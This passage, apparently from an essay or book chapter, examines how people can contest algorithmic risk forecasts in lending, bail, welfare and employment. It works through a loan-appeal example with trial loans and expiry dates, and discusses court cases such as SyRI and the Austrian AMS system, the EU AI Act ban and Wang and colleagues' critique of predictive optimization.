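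A lender should therefore ask the reviewer only about the evidence that the model didn't use, since the model would probably make a better complete forecast. The reviewer reads the rent record and the file, but not the score, and writes down how many times as common such a record is among similar people who repay as among those who default. If the answer is 1.6, the lender divides the applicant's odds of default by 1.6 and gets a forecast of 16.5%. If it is 1.1, the forecast is 22.3% and the refusal stands. Nobody has to weigh the applicant's income again, and as long as the score stays hidden, the reviewer can't choose the figure to produce a particular result.

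The figure is the weak point because it is a guess until the lender has followed enough borrowers with rent records. But the reviewer has written it down, so the applicant can dispute it and the lender can check it later.

### Which cases to refer to a person

Lenders can send some cases to a reviewer without waiting for an appeal, so people don't have to know about an error to get a review. Lenders usually refer people whose scores are close to the cut-off, which is easy because they already have the scores. But the best cases to refer are those where new information could change the decision, and these aren't always the ones closest to the cut-off.

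Suppose the lender again earns £300 on a good loan and loses £1,200 on a default. One applicant scores 21%, and a review could move her score only as far as 20.5% or 21.5%. The lender would refuse her either way, so the review would be wasted. Another applicant scores 40%, but his file is thin, and his bank statements would be equally likely to move his score to 10% or 70%. At 10%, the lender would approve him and expect to earn £150, so the review is worth £75 on average. A rule that refers only people who score between 18% and 24% would review the first applicant instead of the second.

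A lender could find people like him by checking where equally good models disagree. In the Catalan prison study, though, 78 models all agreed on only about 70% of people, so referring every case with any disagreement would send nearly a third of all cases to human review. A lender would need a higher threshold, for example referring people when at least two of ten randomly chosen models would approve them, and would have to pay to build and maintain the other models. It could still miss people, such as long-term tenants, if all the models are wrong about them for the same reason.

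### Letting people prove the forecast wrong

A small loan lets a refused borrower show that she repays. In the United States, some banks offer secured credit cards, backed by a customer deposit that covers the bank's losses. Credit unions offer credit-builder loans, in which the lender keeps the borrowed money in a locked account until the customer has repaid it.

One repaid loan is only weak evidence against a 24% forecast of default, since most people with that risk would repay. Suppose that the lender's applicants with a 24% forecast are a mixture of reliable people, who default on 10% of loans, and risky people, who default on 40%. Suppose also that both groups default on small loans as often as on large ones. The lender gives 100 of these applicants the chance to take a trial loan one-fifth the normal size. It then offers a second trial loan to those who repay the first, and a full loan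 to those who repay both.

| Stage | Borrowers | Average risk | Lender's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial loan | 100 | 24% | −£1,200 |
| Second trial loan | 76 | 21% | −£240 |
| Full loan | 60 | 18% | +£1,440 |

After one repayment the average risk is still above the cut-off, so the lender needs the second loan. At the end, 60 people it would have refused have full loans, and about 49 of them will repay. Before administrative costs, the lender exactly breaks even. It also gains a record of how people who score 24% repay, which it couldn't get by refusing them. If only 15 of the 100 default on the first loan, it has reason to suspect that its model overestimates the risk at that score.

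A trial loan can also hurt people. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (2023), Jeremy Burke and colleagues found that credit-builder loans at a credit union in St. Louis did not improve credit scores on average. People without existing loans tended to benefit, while some who already had loans fell behind on them. A lender should therefore be more willing to offer a trial loan to our applicant, who has little debt, than to someone already struggling with repayments.

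Bail courts use the same idea when they release a defendant under supervision. Once he has a record of attending court, the judge can relax the terms, since the law lets judges amend conditions of release at any time. Attendance under supervision is only partial evidence of what he would do without it, because the text messages and visits may be the reason he came. But the court's aim is for him to attend, so it has less need than a lender to know why he did. However, a mistake can seriously harm other people, and a judge can't limit the harm of a violent crime the way a lender limits the size of a loan.

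Resits work the same way in education. But a trial does little more than correct the record if it ends after the opportunity has gone, as the autumn exams of 2020 usually did.

### When a forecast expires

Forecasts become less reliable as people's lives change, yet old scores can remain in use long afterwards. An expiry date removes the need to appeal against an outdated score. Our lender's forecast covers two years, so using the 24% after that makes no sense. The lender should also compute a new score whenever she applies again or sends new facts.

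Laws more often set expiry dates for a forecast's inputs. American credit-reporting companies must drop most bad debts after seven years. The PSA gives more weight to a missed hearing from the past two years than to an older one. These limits help people whose records are worse than their present circumstances, but the loss of information disadvantages someone else.

Chile provides the best evidence of who is harmed when lenders can't see past defaults. In 2012 its government made credit bureaus stop reporting the past defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman et al., 2018) estimates that people who looked safer to lenders as a result borrowed about 12% more, while people who looked riskier, because lenders could no longer distinguish them from defaulters, borrowed about 6% less, and that total borrowing fell by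 3.5%. The people who lost out included poorer people with short credit histories who had never defaulted, much like our applicant. Recomputing a score from current facts avoids this problem because it doesn't hide anything from the lender.

### Who appeals, and what goes wrong

All of these procedures except automatic referral and expiry require the person to act, and the low appeal rates for Personal Independence Payment and Medicare Advantage suggest that most people don't. In a 2018 survey by Sarah Myers West, which Lyons and colleagues describe, 230 of 519 social media users had appealed a platform's decision to remove their posts and 245 had not. Some of those who hadn't appealed didn't know how, and others didn't expect an answer. Many who did appeal had been told they could but not how. The high appeal rate probably reflects who chose to answer the survey, but the reasons for not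 appealing are plausible.

Money and confidence affect who persists with an appeal, so a good process can end up helping the people who need it least. Help from others can reduce this imbalance. In interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) found that people's ability to contest a decision depended on their dealings with officials and third parties. Criminal defendants in the United States have public defenders, and *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) studies how these lawyers challenge decisions on their clients' behalf. Borrowers rarely have comparable help. The Council of Europe said in a 2020 recommendation that the means of contesting a decision must be affordable and that people can't waive them.

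A lender can also estimate how many applicants it should have approved among those who didn't appeal a refusal. To do this, it could ask 50 of them a month for the evidence it accepts on appeal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules. The register would be much more informative if it included these checks.

Yurrita Semperena found in an experiment that explanations and appeal mechanisms made people rate automated decisions as fairer. A lender could therefore gain goodwill from an appeal process even if no appeal ever succeeded, so it isn't enough for people to feel that an appeal is fair.

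Companies worry more about gaming, with some reason. Colombia used a poverty score that officials calculated from household interviews to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and other benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) found that scores began to pile up just below the cut-off around the time that local officials learned the formula. The cheating worked because officials filled in the forms and could change the answers. A published list of evidence is much harder to game if the lender gets bank statements directly from the bank, with the applicant's permission, and phones to check any unverified letter.

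Delay is a serious objection if it harms the person appealing. An applicant who needs a car for a new job can't wait 37 weeks, the average for a benefit appeal in Britain. Short deadlines help, but organisations miss them. Making the organisation that controls the pace lose money when it is slow works better. The Fair Credit Billing Act does this by stopping the card company from collecting the disputed sum, and an agency that must keep paying benefits until a hearing has a strong reason to hold one soon. A lender can't pay out a disputed loan in the meantime, but its regulator could treat a missed deadline as a decision to offer the trial loan.

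The best-researched objection to appeals is that they make decisions less accurate. In one study, most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm. But in lending, the losses are small. If a reviewer approved 100 applicants with a 24% risk of default for no reason, the lender would expect 76 to repay and a total loss of £6,000, or £60 per applicant. In bail cases, a careless release can lead to a violent crime, and a careless refusal can keep someone in jail for months. Those cases justify paying for lawyers, live witnesses and a judge, and the loan procedure below would be inadequate for them.

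### One appeal from start to finish

No law requires a British lender to follow all of the steps below, but a lender could adopt them without new technology. We assume that our applicant's file is correct.

| Time limit | Document | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Day of application | The lender's notice that it intends to refuse | The score and cut-off; the facts used and where each came from; the published list of evidence and its weights; a reply form; contact details for a free adviser |
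| 21 days to reply | The applicant's reply | Any corrections; facts that the model didn't use; every rented address in the past six years; permission for her bank to send statements |
| 2 working days after the reply | Receipt | The documents received, the reviewer's name and the date of the decision |
| 14 days after the reply | Record of checks | Which facts the lender confirmed, and the forecast with the listed weights applied |
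| 7 more days | Reviewer's assessment | The weight of the evidence outside the list, written before the reviewer sees the score |
| 2 more working days | Decision letter | The findings of fact, the new forecast, an answer to each point, and what she can do next |

The refusal doesn't take effect during the 21 days, so she has no refusal on her record yet. On the ninth day, after a call to the adviser, she writes that the facts in the file are right but the model has no input for rent. She encloses her tenancy agreement and a letter from her landlord. Her bank statements for the past six years show a payment on the first of each month until she moved in with her sister. The adviser has told her not to bother arguing that she is trustworthy.

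The lender applies the weight for four years of rent, and her forecast falls to 20.8%. This is still too high, but she has shown more than the list covers, so her case goes to a reviewer. The reviewer phones the landlord, who confirms all nine years. Because the rent took more than a third of her income for most of that time, the reviewer considers her record more impressive than the listed minimum and gives the whole record a weight of 1.6 instead of the listed 1.2. Her forecast is now 16.5%. The lender approves the loan on the terms she first requested, 32 days after she applied.

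Suppose instead that the reviewer had found nothing to justify more than 1.2. The decision letter would refuse the full loan and offer her the first trial loan, which she could accept within 60 days. If she repaid two six-month trial loans, she would qualify for the full amount after a year. The lender would stop using the 24% as soon as she applied again or sent new facts, and after two years at the latest.

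She could also complain to the lender. Under British rules, it would have eight weeks to send its final response, and she would then have six months to take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman could use the lender's own documents to check whether the lender gave her rent the weight on its published list, phoned the landlord, hid the score from the reviewer and answered each point in her reply. It would probably not decide whether she is a good risk.

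## Challenging the model, or deciding without one

Our applicant has her loan, but the lender's model still doesn't use rent payments as an input. The next long-term tenant with a short credit history will also score 24% and will have to make the same case from the beginning. The reviewer who reads a landlord's letter can change the result for one person, but has no power to change the target, the inputs or the cut-off, which affect everyone who applies.

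These are policy choices, and no fact about a single applicant determines whether a cut-off of 25% is better than one of 20%. An agency that sets an income limit for a benefit usually has to defend the figure in public, but one that buys a scoring system may settle equally important questions in a purchase contract. Wang and colleagues note that agencies often don't realise they are handing policy to the vendor.

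They imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a forecast of whether each applicant will have an accident. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so the state refuses more teenagers from poor areas. Families can't plan, because nobody knows in advance when a child will qualify. A refused teenager could appeal and perhaps correct a wrong address, but her best objections concern the whole scheme, and many other families share them. The families would do better to challenge it together, preferably before the state uses it.

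### Public comment before use

American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones before the rule takes effect. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that programmers altered rules as they turned them into code, so agencies were changing policy without following this procedure. The concern is greater with a trained model because nobody has written down the rule it applies.

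Katherine Strandburg addressed that problem in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019). She concluded that an agency can explain a lot about an opaque tool, including its purpose, its data and how staff will use it, and that these explanations can serve much of the purpose that reasons serve in ordinary rule-making. The agency will find it harder to explain how the tool will treat unusual cases, which our applicant would most want to know.

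Challenging a method before it is used can prevent its adoption, as happened with an American proposal for allocating kidneys. The proposed method would have considered how many years each patient was likely to gain from a transplant. According to Wang and colleagues, the forecast put two patients in the wrong order about 32% of the time. The method also favoured people whose kidneys failed young, which gave patients a reason not to look after their kidneys. Both problems contributed to the proposal's rejection. A patient appealing against their place on the waiting list could hardly have got the whole method withdrawn.

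Consultation works only if people can see what they are commenting on. Ofqual consulted the public about the 2020 grades in April but published its full method on results day, too late for comments to improve it. Organised groups tend to comment more than anyone else. Private lenders generally have no duty to consult, so consultation would do little for our applicant unless a regulator wrote the rules for credit scoring.

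### Audits by outsiders

Some faults in a model show up only when someone checks its results across many people. In 2017 the American company Epic released a tool to forecast sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. A 2021 study found an accuracy of 0.63. After news reports, Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version.

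Dutch probation services had a worse problem with OxRec, a tool that forecasts whether suspects and convicted people will reoffend. They used it about 44,000 times a year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported in *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* that someone had swapped formulas in the software, so it had never forecast reoffending accurately. It had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of the recommendations. In answers to the lower house of parliament, the government put the error rate at about 21% for reoffending in general and 6% for violent reoffending.

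An offender who checked every input in his file would have found nothing wrong. Finding the fault required comparing the software with its design. The probation services paused OxRec on 12 February, but the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security intends to bring it back after repairs because it makes advice more efficient and consistent.

Repairing the formulas won't settle which inputs the tool should use. The government confirmed to the Tweede Kamer (2026) that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically related to reoffending. It argues that inputs that may discriminate indirectly can be justified under strict conditions. An auditor can measure how much accuracy the tool would lose without these inputs, but parliament has to decide whether that accuracy justifies the unequal treatment.

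### The Dutch welfare-fraud case

Another Dutch system, SyRI, let benefit agencies, the tax authority and local councils pool their records to find people worth investigating for fraud. The software gave points for risk indicators, such as signs that two people claiming benefits at different addresses lived together. Analysts then looked at those who scored above a cut-off and could file a "risk report" on them, but nobody notified the people concerned.

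Several campaign groups and two writers sued the state. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges refused to hear the two writers' claims because they hadn't shown any concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data, which would have been hard to find with so little information about the system. The court heard four of the groups, because Dutch law lets such organisations sue on behalf of the people whose interests they promote. A trade union federation joined them.

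The judges accepted the state's argument that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify linking records, and they didn't require proof in advance that SyRI worked. But they found that the law breached the right to private life because the system was too hard to check. The state didn't disclose the indicators, the model or how anyone had validated them, so the judges couldn't examine them. They found it hard to see how a person could defend themselves against a risk report. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and nobody could tell whether the model was biased against poor people or immigrants. The analysts' check for mistakes wasn't enough, since how they made the final selection was secret too. No independent body reviewed each project beforehand.

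The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, which stopped the system for everyone. It objected to the law in its existing form, so a scoring system with published indicators and independent review might be lawful. The case concerned suspected fraud, which an investigator can confirm or rule out by visiting the address, so the judges didn't have to decide what the state owes a person when nobody can test the forecast about them.

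### Scoring jobseekers in Austria

In 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a system to estimate a jobseeker's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period. Its inputs included age group, sex, education, health problems, caring duties and career history, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's highest administrative court. The system did not take into account motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

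The AMS planned to spend most on people with middling chances of finding work. People with low chances would keep 90–95% of the support measures but lose access to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. This policy doesn't follow from the forecast, because the score doesn't show whether a 55-year-old with a low chance would gain nothing from a course or more than anyone else. If he disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record that, but he couldn't use their conversation to challenge the spending policy.

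In August 2020, before use of the system became compulsory, the data protection authority banned the whole system from January 2021 unless the service could show a proper legal basis. A federal court lifted the ban that December. In December 2023, two weeks after the EU's *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the federal court's judgment. Following *SCHUFA*, it held that the system could still fall under Article 22 even though advisers had the final say, and it told the lower court to establish how much the score had influenced their decisions.

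The lower court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025. It found that advisers had full authority to override the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Advisers interviewed each jobseeker first, the software couldn't undo their corrections, and offices watched for advisers who routinely accepted the score. The court didn't allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

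The victory came too late for the AMS to use the system. It had deleted the system's data in 2020 and lost most of an investment of about €2.5 million, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said it wouldn't revive the project (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*). This shows a drawback of stopping a system early. A ban that a court later lifted kept the system out of use for five years, and nobody learned whether it would have helped jobseekers. The dispute was about legal authority and the adviser's role, so it didn't settle who should get the training.

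### Forbidding a forecast

The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or a personality assessment, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of a police tool that relies only on age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The reasoning is that the authorities should judge people on what they have done. A person subject to a banned forecast doesn't have to show that it was wrong.

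The ban will cover few people, though. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that it excludes forecasts about places, forecasts about administrative offences (which could include some benefit fraud), and software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A tool that counts past convictions, or one like the PSA, would therefore probably be lawful. Such tools face the Act's rules for high-risk systems instead, if they count as AI. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues) discusses whether a tool like OxRec counts, since it uses classical statistics. The ban doesn't affect lending.

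### Illegitimate by default

Wang and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on anyone who uses this kind of system. They use the term predictive optimization for machine learning that forecasts an individual's future in order to make a decision about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. The eight cover bail, child protection, hiring, student dropout, credit, suicide, medical need and life insurance. They tested each against seven objections:

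- A good forecast may not lead to a good decision. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving to another city, and tutoring would help only the first.
- The target may not match what people care about. Courts want to know about future crimes, but the data record arrests.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the model judges. Upstart, a company whose model lenders use, has repayment data only on people who received loans.
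- Lives are hard to forecast. A formula with two inputs predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had 137.
- Adjusting the algorithm can't remove every disparity between groups. If two groups default at different rates, a calibrated model that makes mistakes can't also give both the same rate of false alarms.
- Letting people contest decisions properly uses up the savings that the system promised.
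- People adapt to the model. Some open store credit cards just to improve their credit scores.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case, and they argue that no technical change removes the flaws. They think a system can't be legitimate if it isn't as accurate, fair and efficient as its developers claim, so they would presume that a new system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

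Their rubric has 27 questions, two to five for each objection. Developers are meant to answer them before a model is used, and campaigners and journalists are meant to press for answers. Under the third objection, our lender would have to explain how it knows that 24% of people with her score default if it lends to none of them.

The evidence is more uneven than the conclusion suggests. More than half of the 56 findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, including six of the seven about Upstart. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the companies' secrecy. That explanation is plausible, and the secrecy is a reason to make developers produce the evidence. However, a partial finding shows that a flaw probably exists without showing how much harm it does. Several of the objections also apply to judges and to income limits, which forecast badly too.

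The presumption is meant to require more of a government than of a company, and more when people have no alternative, when the harm is severe, or when the decision imposes a burden rather than merely withholding an opportunity. Bail decisions meet all four conditions, while a loan refused by one of many lenders meets at most one or two.

Their objection about contestability is that an adequate appeals process would use up the savings from using a model. They think people need an explanation, access to their data and to details of the model, and a review that can correct mistakes, and they found none of the eight systems satisfactory. But appeals needn't use up the savings. Suppose a lender used to spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 applications, 333 hours in all. Its model now refuses 400 people, and 40 of them appeal. If each appeal takes two hours, the lender spends 80 hours and keeps about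 three-quarters of the saving. If all 400 appealed, it would spend 800 hours, more than twice what it spent before. The saving depends on most refused people not appealing, including those who would have won.

### The defence of forecasting

Defenders of forecasts compare them with the rules and human judgement they replace. According to Wang and colleagues, the researchers Johnson and Zhang argue that the rules for public aid pursue vague goals that nobody tests, use crude thresholds, and include categories that interest groups pushed for. Human judgement is inconsistent and expensive. A model has an explicit target, whereas an official needn't state any goal, and defenders argue that a biased model is easier to correct than a biased person.

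On this view, people who reject forecasting are handing decisions back to officials whose reasons nobody has examined, which will harm other people. In the New York bail simulation, judges using a model could have jailed far fewer defendants without increasing crime. A lender with a more accurate model can find good borrowers whom a minimum income requirement would exclude.

Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors add that some decisions need only a forecast, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Their medical example is hip and knee replacement, which does little for patients who die within a year. They estimated that if the operations planned for the riskiest 10% of patients went to others instead, 10,512 futile operations would be avoided. Wang and colleagues reply that this would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived longer than a year, nearly four for each futile operation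 avoided. Defenders can answer that other patients would get those operations. Whether that exchange is fair depends on the risk cut-off, and patients should have a say in the cut-off before a hospital adopts the model.

Much of this defence is compatible with putting the burden of proof on the developer. A court can run a randomised trial to test whether a tool cuts detention, as courts in Utah and Wisconsin have done with the PSA. But a lender may wait years to see who defaults, and a strict rule would keep good models as well as bad ones out of use in the meantime. Replacing an opaque model also does not always reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite research in which formulas simple enough to work out by hand did about as well as machine learning, and FICO kept a simpler model for its credit scores after finding that complex ones were only slightly better.

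### Four alternatives

Suppose 1,000 people apply to our lender. Of these, 600 have a 10% chance of default and 400 have a 30% chance. The lender earns £300 on each loan that is repaid and loses £1,200 on each default. Its model separates the two groups perfectly, which no real model would. A minimum-income rule is less precise and accepts 450 of the safer group and 150 of the riskier one. A lottery picks 600 people at random. The lender could also lend to everyone, or lend to everyone and use the forecast to offer the riskier 400 a budgeting adviser. We assume the adviser costs £40 a person and cuts that group's default rate to 24%.

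| Method | Defaults | Good borrowers refused | Lender's profit | What a person can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by forecast | 60 | 280 | £90,000 | The inputs, evidence the model left out and, with others, the cut-off |
| Minimum income | 90 | 310 | £45,000 | Whether she meets the minimum, and whether it is sensible |
| Lottery | 108 | 328 | £18,000 | Whether she could enter, and whether the draw was honest |
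| Loans for everyone | 180 | 0 | £30,000 | No refusal to contest |
| Loans for everyone, with help for the riskier group | 156 | 0 | £50,000 | Not being offered help |

The minimum income gives people the clearest argument on appeal, but here the lender turns away 30 more good borrowers with it than with the forecast, and has 30 more defaults. Stated criteria make more sense when accuracy isn't the only aim. Wang and colleagues point to the first COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States, which went to categories such as health workers and older people. Ranking people by their forecast risk of death would have ignored what health workers were owed for putting themselves in danger, and people could not have worked out when their turn would come. Under the categories, a nurse whom a clinic wrongly turned away could show her hospital badge. Officials can also use forecasts to draw up the categories,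 as they partly did in giving priority to older people.

A lottery works poorly for lending because the lender can tell applicants apart and has no fixed number of loans to give. It suits research grants or university places better, where there may be more good candidates than places and no reliable way to rank them. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though not for bail, where equal treatment matters more. Someone who loses a lottery has little to contest, but no one has made a prediction about her either. A lender could still approve a few applicants at random from those it would normally refuse, to learn whether they repay.

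Lending to everyone removes the need to appeal, but it triples the number of defaults, which hurt borrowers as well as the lender. The lender can do it only because the average risk here, 18%, is below its break-even point of 20%. Providing something to everyone is more attractive when it is cheap. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed hearings, and a court can send reminders to all defendants without scoring them.

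Using forecasts only to offer help makes their errors much less harmful. In the example, 280 people who would have repaid anyway are offered advice they don't need instead of being refused a loan. But for the lender to profit as much as it would by refusing the riskier group, the advice would have to cut that group's default rate from 30% to about 17%, which is a lot to expect from budgeting advice.

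Help also has to be plentiful and voluntary. The Austrian system was meant to help jobseekers, but people with low scores would have lost access to the expensive courses. In Allegheny County, a high score can lead to a family being investigated, and Wang and colleagues describe a concern that parents who feel watched will stop asking for support. Jobseekers who lose a course and parents who are investigated need the same chance to contest the forecast as refused borrowers.
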